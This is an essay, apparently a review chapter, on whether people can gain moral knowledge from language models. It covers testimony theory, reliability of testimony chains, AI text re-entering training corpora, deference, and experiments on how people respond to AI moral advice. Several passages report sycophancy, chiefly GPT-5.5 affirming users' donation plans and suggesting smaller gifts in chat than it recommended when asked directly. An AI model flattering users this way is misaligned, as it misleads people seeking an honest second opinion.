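Brandom illustrates the first step with a two-year-old who confidently says "The house is on fire" but doesn't grab his favourite toy and run. He doesn't grasp what his words commit him to, so he can't mean them. Sparrow and Flenady similarly argue that ChatGPT can report that something red isn't green, but can't stop at a red light, and that nobody could hold it responsible for failing to. Their point about stopping is less convincing than their point about responsibility, since an engineer could connect a model to a car's brakes but would find it harder to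 make the model responsible.

Most writers on AI ethics accept the third step, though for different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady argue that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to tell remorse from, say, irritation at being caught. They say we do this by looking at people's faces and listening to their voices, and that machines lack the right kind of expressive body. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this reason is controversial, but their overall argument needs only its conclusion, that machines aren't responsible.

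They think we rarely notice the gap because someone has usually vouched for the machine. If you trust a hospital scanner, you are trusting the people who tested it and would have to answer for its mistakes. It is less clear who has vouched for the answer about meat. The developer might vouch for the model in general without being willing to defend this verdict. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and couldn't check.

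Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether a person who trusts moral testimony can pass blame, or requests for justification, back to the speaker. If a sceptical butcher challenges Eleanor, she could at least send him to her friend. If she sends him to the model, it will produce more sentences, but on Sparrow and Flenady's view it can't take over any of her responsibility.

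### Reading a model like an instrument

The fifth step is the easiest to attack. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees is a good reason to believe that it is 20 degrees, even though nobody has asserted it. Brandom himself allows something similar for a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot squawks reliably, you can infer that something red is nearby, although the parrot doesn't know what "red" means.

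Sparrow and Flenady accept this. They say a person might watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. So the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Eleanor may reason "this model usually gives the right answer to such questions, and it has answered that eating meat is wrong", but not "the model has told me, so I can take its word".

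Eleanor faces McGrath's problem of checking a moral adviser's record. You can test the parrot by holding up coloured cards, but Eleanor has no similar way to check the model's moral advice.

Other philosophers agree that language models don't literally testify but draw different conclusions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and assumes that current systems have no such intentions. He suggests treating them as if they were testifiers, as scientists use a model that resembles its target in only some ways. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that nobody is justified in believing something merely because a language model produced it.

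People may find it hard to treat a chatbot as an instrument. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts chatbots, to which many people now grant intellectual authority, with calculators, clocks and maps, to which they usually don't. One of its examples is an AI-enabled washing machine that consistently underestimates the time left in a cycle. Its owner can learn to add ten minutes. A chatbot explains its answers in fluent sentences, and it is harder to know how to correct for its errors.

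But Eleanor doesn't need to settle any of this if the model gives her an argument she can check for herself, just as she could check an argument in an anonymous comment.

### Passing on what the source lacks

Jennifer Lackey argues against the intuitive view that you can't get knowledge from a source that has none. Her best-known counterexample is a teacher called Stella, whose case Carter and Nickel discuss at length in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella is a devout creationist who admits that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. She prepares her lesson from reliable sources and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and seem to know it, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

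Paul Faulkner replies that the biologists Stella relied on knew what she taught, so the knowledge still came from someone earlier in the chain. A defender of language models could say the same about the people who wrote the training text. But this reply wouldn't cover a model's verdict on a case that no writer had considered, such as the promise that Nadia's phone made without asking her.

Carter and Nickel describe a case in which nobody who passes on a claim knows it to be true. Three religious physicists each observe a particle whose existence counts against their faith. One publishes the finding and the other two referee it, but none of them believes it. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, teaches it to her physics class. If the pupils now know that the particle exists, their knowledge depends on the process being reliable and doesn't require that anyone earlier in the chain knew.

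If that is right, a model without beliefs could still give Eleanor moral knowledge. But Stella and the physicists were reliable because they understood the evidence and cared about reporting it accurately. Carter and Nickel also describe Ian, an eight-year-old who repeats a helpline's instructions for fixing the internet without understanding them. His father can rely on him only because the helpline is reliable and Ian repeats things accurately. A model also produces new verdicts, so a user needs some other reason to think those are reliable.

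Speakers may also have to meet a higher standard for moral assertions than for other assertions. Kelp (2020), in *Moral Assertion*, argues that the rules for making moral assertions centrally involve moral understanding. Anyone who knows that the local pub is showing the match tonight may tell others. If Kelp is right, someone who has merely heard that eating meat is wrong may not be entitled to assert it in the same way. A listener might still learn something from her assertion, even if she shouldn't have made it.

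*Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2019) applies a version of Stella's case to understanding. Lilith is a science teacher who denies that people are causing climate change. She has studied the standard theory and can say how its claims fit together, draw conclusions from it, use it to make predictions and answer pupils' questions. Malfatti thinks Lilith understands the *theory* but not climate change itself, because she rejects the theory that explains it. Her pupils, who take her to be sincere, accept the theory and can come to understand climate change.

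Malfatti concludes that a teacher can give pupils an understanding she lacks, provided she understands the theory she is teaching. None of the abilities Malfatti lists requires believing the theory, so her account doesn't rule out a source that believes nothing. She limits her conclusion to empirical subjects, but something similar could happen in ethics. If Owen read a model's explanation of why mimicking Martin's stammer was cruel and suddenly saw what he had done, he would have gained understanding whether or not the model had any.

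Malfatti agrees with Hills that hearers have to do more than believe what they are told. A user who asks only for a verdict depends completely on the model's reliability, but if she works through its reasons until she grasps them, the model's own understanding matters much less because she no longer relies on its testimony. But a source without understanding may produce bad explanations that sound good, and a beginner may not notice.

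### From the writers to the user

A moral verdict passes through several hands before it reaches Eleanor. A writer has to judge correctly, the model has to reproduce the writer's verdict, and Eleanor has to take the answer the right way. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and each of these links gets it right with probability r and reverses it otherwise, independently of the others. After k links, the probability that the final answer is correct is

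(1 + (2r − 1)^k) / 2

If r is 0.9, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.90 after one link. After two links it is 0.82, because the answer is correct if both links are right (0.81) or if the second reverses the first one's mistake (0.01). After three it is 0.76, and after ten it is 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss.

One unreliable step in a chain of testimony can cancel the benefit of the reliable ones. If a writer is right 60% of the time and a model reproduces the writer's verdicts with 99% accuracy, the model's answers are right 59.8% of the time. Even a model that reproduced every verdict perfectly would be right only 60% of the time.

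But a model learns from many writers, and it may do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every writer is equally likely to answer each question, a model that reproduces the exact mix of their answers can't do better than the best writer. If half the writers are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, such a model will be right 75% of the time. However, a model that always gives its most probable answer in effect takes a majority vote, which may be right more often than any single writer.

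Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on chess games. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of variety in the games.

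In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect with invented facts. They trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, and it answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts made different mistakes, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. This wouldn't work with yes-or-no questions. If each writer were right only 20% of the time about whether an act is wrong, about 80% of writers would give the same wrong answer to each question, and the majority would nearly always be mistaken.

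Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. In the first, people write mostly about what they know, so the best judges of a question supply most of the text about it. That may be true when nurses write about caring for dying patients, but people also write a lot about moral questions because they are angry or have something to gain. In the second, the model combines what different people know. If one writer shows that cuttlefish are intelligent and another argues that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, the model could conclude that it is wrong to eat cuttlefish, even if neither writer had considered the question.

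A model could therefore exceed the chain's limit if the writers were right more often than not and made different mistakes, or if the text contained parts of the answer that nobody had put together. With 101 independent writers who are each right 60% of the time, the jury theorem implies that the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the two later links are each right 90% of the time, Eleanor gets the correct answer 81% of the time, compared with 56% if the model had learned from only one writer. But a prejudice that most writers share would also reach her.

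### Ten friends who asked the same model

Suppose you think it is fine to read your partner's messages, and ten friends separately tell you it is wrong. If each friend is independently right 60% of the time, and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if they all asked the same model, which is also right 60% of the time, and passed on its answer, the ten of them give you only as much evidence as one friend would, and you should be only 60% confident that they are right.

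This *false corroboration* is easy to miss because each friend will probably put the answer in her own words and may have forgotten where she got it. Asking a second model may not help much if both models learned from the same text.

Friends' agreement is stronger evidence if they thought about the answer before passing it on. Suppose each friend would notice a mistake 20% of the time and would never reject a correct answer. If the model was wrong, the chance that all ten missed it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Their agreement then raises the probability that it is wrong to read the messages from 60% to about 93%. So optimists, who care about reliability, also have a reason to want people to think about what a model tells them, because people who merely repeat its answers no longer provide a check for anyone else.

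### When AI text returns to the corpus

Developers train new models partly on recent web pages, and people now use models to write many of those pages. A model's moral verdict can therefore become part of the testimony its successor learns from, often under a human name.

In the earlier example of a forum where 70% of people say it is wrong to read your partner's messages, a model that always gives the most probable answer will answer "wrong" every time. If people paste its answers into the forum until they make up 30% of the replies, the share of "wrong" rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3, or 79%, although nobody has changed their mind. If they made up half the replies, it would be 85%. If the model had answered "wrong" 70% of the time, the share would have stayed at 70%. The distortion arises because the model is more one-sided than the people, as Russo and colleagues found models to be.

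Unusual views can also disappear by chance. Suppose one writer in a thousand holds a certain view, and a model expresses it at exactly the same rate. If developers collect 1,000 of the model's answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses the view. In that case, a new model trained only on those answers would have no examples of it. Some views that nearly everyone now accepts, such as that slavery is wrong, were once rare in many places.

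These calculations simplify a great deal. Developers can filter their data, and new human writing still enters the corpus. The share of new moral writing that comes from models is also hard to know, because people seldom label it. But the chess results suggest that the variety of the sources matters as well as their skill. If more and more moral writing starts from the same few models, a later model will have fewer independent judgements to combine, even if its training corpus is larger.

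### When deference is warranted

Even if a model is reliable, a user still has to decide how much weight to give its verdict. One view, which Lange (2025) calls AI preemptionism in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that the verdict should replace her own reasons. The argument is that if a source has a better record than she does, mixing in her own opinion will only make her less accurate.

Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the verdict is one reason to weigh alongside others. Suppose the earlier adviser is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. When you agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time, but when you disagree, she is right only about 79% of the time. You should lean towards the adviser in both cases, but if you ignore your own judgement, you can't tell which case you are in, so you will be 90% confident every time and never know when to look more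 closely.

Lange also thinks it is riskier to replace your own reasons with an AI system's judgment than with a human expert's. A doctor may hesitate or contradict herself, which gives her patient a reason to be careful, but a system can be wrong without any such sign. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with a system's unexplained diagnosis no longer understands the case.

His proposal is that people should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of the following is true:

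- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system probably didn't consider

Lange is writing about expert fields such as medicine, but moral questions often meet these conditions too. Nobody can show that a model is right about meat in the way a hospital can show that a scanner detects tumours, and thoughtful people disagree about the answer. Under his rules, Eleanor should therefore not defer, and Sliwa would say the same. The last condition also applies widely. For example, Nadia knows how Leo sounded when he said he would manage without her, but the model has only what she typed.

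### What each side would tell a user

A pessimist who agrees with Hills would tell a user to ask the model for facts, arguments and objections, and then make up her own mind. The user could also write down her answer before reading the model's, so that a disagreement would prompt her to check her reasoning. If she had to act before she understood the question, most pessimists would allow her to follow the model's advice and return to the question later.

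An optimist about moral testimony would tell someone who consults a model to treat it like any other adviser. She should check whether it is reliable on this kind of question, look for people who reached their view without consulting it, and defer if she has good reason to. If following the model would make her less likely to wrong someone, then by Enoch's argument from risk she may even have a duty to follow it. She could still work out the reasons later.

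Optimists and pessimists would often give the same advice about Eleanor's question, because she has time to think and the answer is controversial. They would differ more about Tom and Sara's wedding bill. An optimist could let the couple accept a reliable answer, while a pessimist would think they had missed something unless they understood why it was right.

However, Tom and Sara asked a friend because they didn't trust themselves to be impartial. If they ask a model, they choose which facts to include and can rephrase the question until they like the answer. A model that tends to agree with its users would then repeat their own bias, and they might mistake its answer for a second opinion.

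## How people respond to moral advice from AI

Suppose Eleanor reads a model's answer to her question about meat. Researchers could ask her how good the answer is, which measures its *perceived quality*, or how reliable she thinks the model is, which measures *trust*. They could also ask for her view on meat before and after she reads it. If her view has moved towards the model's verdict, the answer has *persuaded* her. If it moved because of the verdict itself rather than because she found the reasons convincing, she has *deferred*, at least in part. Eleanor might admire the answer without changing her view, or change her view even though she distrusts the model.

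### How good the advice seems

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times Magazine column. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people recruited online to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports that the study covered 50 dilemmas and that raters saw no significant difference in nuance. A team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School made a similar comparison using GPT-4. Students, ethics experts and online recruits saw no significant difference in value between the two sets of advice.

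Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. If so, the ratings measure how much the advice appeals to readers rather than how good it is.

The appeal of AI moral advice may also depend on its style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that GPT-4 had written some of them. The Psychologist reports that participants tended to rate GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational than the human ones. But undergraduates had written the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

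### Whether people trust the adviser

People are warier of moral advice when they know it comes from a machine. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants, summarised in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when they gave utilitarian advice, such as to harm a few people for the greater good, and they expected AI to give more of it than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

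In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed AI had written it, whoever had actually written it. They read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. Yet they had no overall preference for justifications that people had actually written, and they preferred the models' in especially hard moral cases.

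Participants agreed less with moral justifications they believed came from AI, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. But some participants may have disliked a justification first and then guessed that a machine wrote it. To find out whether the belief itself lowers agreement, researchers would have to tell participants, at random, that a text came from a person or from AI.

The wariness may also fade as models become more capable. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with about 3,900 participants. In one, 739 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Some then read that a scientific breakthrough had made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. They rated either one as more moral than before, but the increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale. Trust increased only for OmegaAI.

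Myers and Everett think this inference is risky because an intelligent system could in principle have almost any goals. They accept that today's more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Nobody in these studies received moral advice, so the results concern how much people would trust an adviser rather than whether they would follow its advice.

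### Separating persuasion from deference

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated whether AI advice changes people's moral judgements, and why. They used dilemmas like that of someone who agrees to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online and must decide whether to keep his promise.

In one study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but in half of the conditions the researchers credited it to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Crediting the advice to the philosopher rather than ChatGPT did not significantly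 change this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1).

Participants could have changed their judgments because they found the reasons good or because they deferred to the adviser. Landes and colleagues therefore looked for two signs of deference. If people defer to advisers they think well of, the same advice should persuade them more when it comes from a better adviser. If people are relying on the adviser's word, a recommendation should persuade them about as much whether or not it comes with reasons.

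The second study looked for the first sign. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the bad version suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the good version's advice at 38.0 on average and the bad version's at −33.4.

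They then saw prewritten advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI, and answered again. Their answers changed by 18.5 points on average. Advice from the bad version was no less persuasive, so participants weren't simply deferring to an adviser with a good record.

The third study looked for the second sign, using only selfish advice and the useful version of AdviceAI. The 663 participants saw one of three kinds of support for the recommendation:

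- *Good reasons*, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education.
- *No reasons*, only a restatement of the dilemma to make the advice equally long.
- *Absurd reasons*, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

Without reasons, the recommendation made answers 6.9 points more selfish. Adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive, and adding absurd ones made answers 6.9 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

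This is a clever design, but the conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The first two groups together moved by 8.4 points. Since the groups were about the same size, those who saw good reasons must have moved by roughly 10 points, compared with 7 for those who saw none. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, or nearly 9 points here, so it might have missed a modest effect of good reasons.

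Participants also knew the main selfish reason before AdviceAI recommended anything, since the dilemma mentions the extra $100. The recommendation may have made some of them reconsider how much the money mattered, and reconsidering a reason they already had isn't the same as taking AdviceAI's word. A fourth group that read the restatement without a recommendation would have helped show how much of the change came from AdviceAI's verdict.

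This is also not deference in Hills's sense, which requires a belief to rest *solely* on someone else's judgement. Landes and colleagues define deference more broadly, to include giving someone's word considerable weight among other evidence. A person who moves 7 points on a 100-point scale is still relying mostly on her own judgement.

Other experiments support parts of their account. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people with or without an argument. In an earlier paper, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, they showed that ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice under some wordings of the question and against it under others. They recruited 1,851 Americans for the earlier paper's experiment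 but analysed only the 767 who could say who had advised them and what the advice was. Leaving out people who hadn't absorbed the advice may make it look more influential than it would be for a typical reader.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as an expert's did, though it didn't affect every kind of decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but how much people trusted AI made no difference. This fits the first study by Landes and colleagues, in which participants trusted the philosopher more but were no more persuaded by him.

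*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with more than 30% of its younger and older participants completely reversing a moral judgement after reading a model's counterarguments. But the counterarguments gave participants reasons to consider, so the reversals don't show that people deferred to the model. The study also had no group that read counterarguments from a person.

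### Why the findings seem to conflict

An experiment with real money seems to contradict several of these results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

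Participants rated GPT-5.5 as 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as 0.89 standard deviations better. But the average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences between these pledges was significant.

| What researchers measured | How they measured it | Result |
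|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | Dillion: ratings of advice from GPT-4o and Appiah | Higher for AI |
| Trust | Myers and Everett (2025): ratings of AI and human advisers giving the same advice | Higher for humans |
| Trust | Maier and colleagues: ratings after a live chat | Higher for AI |
| Persuasion | Landes and colleagues: answers after selfish or altruistic advice | Advice had an effect, and the adviser's label didn't |
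| Persuasion | Maier and colleagues: donations after an open conversation | No significant effect |
| Deference | Landes and colleagues: change in answers with good reasons and with none | No significant difference |

The two results on trust differ because participants compared AI with different people and had different information to judge them by. Myers and Everett kept the advice the same, so only the kind of adviser could affect trust. In the lottery experiment, the human advisers were strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation and gave fewer facts and reasons than the model, which averaged 525 words. People may distrust AI advice in general and still prefer a detailed answer from a model to a short one from a stranger.

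The results on persuasion differ because Landes and colleagues pushed everyone in a group the same way, while GPT-5.5 mostly supported what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity every time in 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in chats averaged only £36.70. Advice that agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds, and if it led some to give more and others less, the average would hide this. The comparison with no advice also does not rule out an effect, because the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the model's advice made no difference as if it made one.

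### Whether the effects last

Critics of AI advisers worry about *moral deskilling*, the gradual loss of moral abilities that people stop using. If Eleanor asks a model every time she faces a moral question, she may get worse at noticing what matters and weighing reasons. But she might instead get better, like Sliwa's trainee with the X-rays.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed participants for longer than the other experiments did. Its 124 participants judged the same 20 dilemmas three times. They first answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o before answering. One version argued from moral rules, and the other from what would produce the most well-being. Two weeks after that, participants answered alone again.

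Each model moved people towards its own kind of reasoning. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards moral rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards good consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that participants had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their earlier verdicts.

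In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged new policies as well as the original dilemmas. The model that argued from rules made participants lean more towards rules, and this shift was associated with less support for policies on subjects as different as abortion and compulsory vaccination. The other model's influence didn't carry over to the policies. The result shows that a shift can spread to new questions, but not that it lasts, because participants judged the policies straight after the dilemmas.

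A shift in outlook is not itself a change in skill, since someone who now cares more about rules may reason just as well as before. To study deskilling, researchers would have to give some people an AI moral adviser for months, then test them and a comparison group who had no adviser on new cases without AI. The test could measure Hills's six abilities.

A single session can show that people accepted a recommendation without much thought on one occasion, but it would take a longer study to show that they lose the ability to think it through. The participants also weren't making a real decision that affected someone they knew, and might have thought harder if they had been. On the other hand, one exchange with AdviceAI is weak evidence of how asking a chatbot for advice every day affects someone.

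Evidence from other activities is mixed on whether using machines weakens people's own skills. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, cite research linking habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory, but also mention professional Go players who improved by studying how AI plays. These players still had to choose their own moves, whereas drivers can follow directions without learning the route. But a Go player also finds out who won, while Eleanor has no comparable way of learning whether she was right about meat.

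### Advisers that make people think

Landes and colleagues apply Hills's distinction between transmission and propagation to AI advisers. They call advisers that give verdicts for users to accept on trust *authority machines*, and those that help users see the answer for themselves *inspiration machines*. Their case for inspiration machines runs roughly as follows:

1. An adviser improves someone morally only if it improves her motives, and not just what she does.
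2. Someone who simply follows verdicts keeps the motives she had. If she loses access to the adviser, she is no better at acting well than before.
3. Her moral abilities may also weaken because she no longer exercises them.
4. An adviser that gets her to think through the question exercises those abilities and can make her care more about what is at stake.
5. So developers who want to improve people morally should build advisers that inspire thought, not advisers that issue verdicts.

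If Nadia has promised to drive Leo to hospital, an authority machine would tell her to keep her promise, while an inspiration machine might ask what Leo gave up because of it. Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic adviser proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which asks users for their reasons, supplies relevant facts and points out contradictions. They prefer it to advisers that apply values users have chosen in advance, because these never prompt users to question those values.

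Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough to make people think for themselves. "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" can imply that ordering it is wrong, while a blunt claim can make someone think if she treats it as something to test. The adviser has to seem worth listening to, but not like an authority.

An optimist can object to the first step. Sam, who phones a friend while a child is drowning, needs to hear "jump in", and the child could die while he answers questions about his values. Others have more time but still do better with a plain answer. A Socratic adviser would give Tom and Sara more chances to talk themselves into the answer that saves them money, and the woman who can't tell whether her emails are rude may need to be told.

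Landes and colleagues could accept all this, since they admit that deferring lets people learn things they couldn't check themselves. They ask what makes people morally better, not what leads to the best action today. But a developer must decide what the model does when Sam asks, and Sam's moral growth matters less than the child. Where a mistake would mainly harm someone else, Enoch's argument from risk gives the developer a strong reason to have the model answer.

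Their proposal is more convincing for people like Nadia, who has until Friday and can see what matters if prompted. The AdviceAI experiment gives it some indirect support. If reasons add little to the effect of a verdict, a developer can't assume that explaining the model's answer will make users think the problem through. But the experiment didn't test the effect of questions. Landes and colleagues admit that thinking through a moral problem is tiring, and Nadia might close the chat and stay in bed. A model as agreeable as GPT-5.5 was about the lottery might even help her justify staying there.
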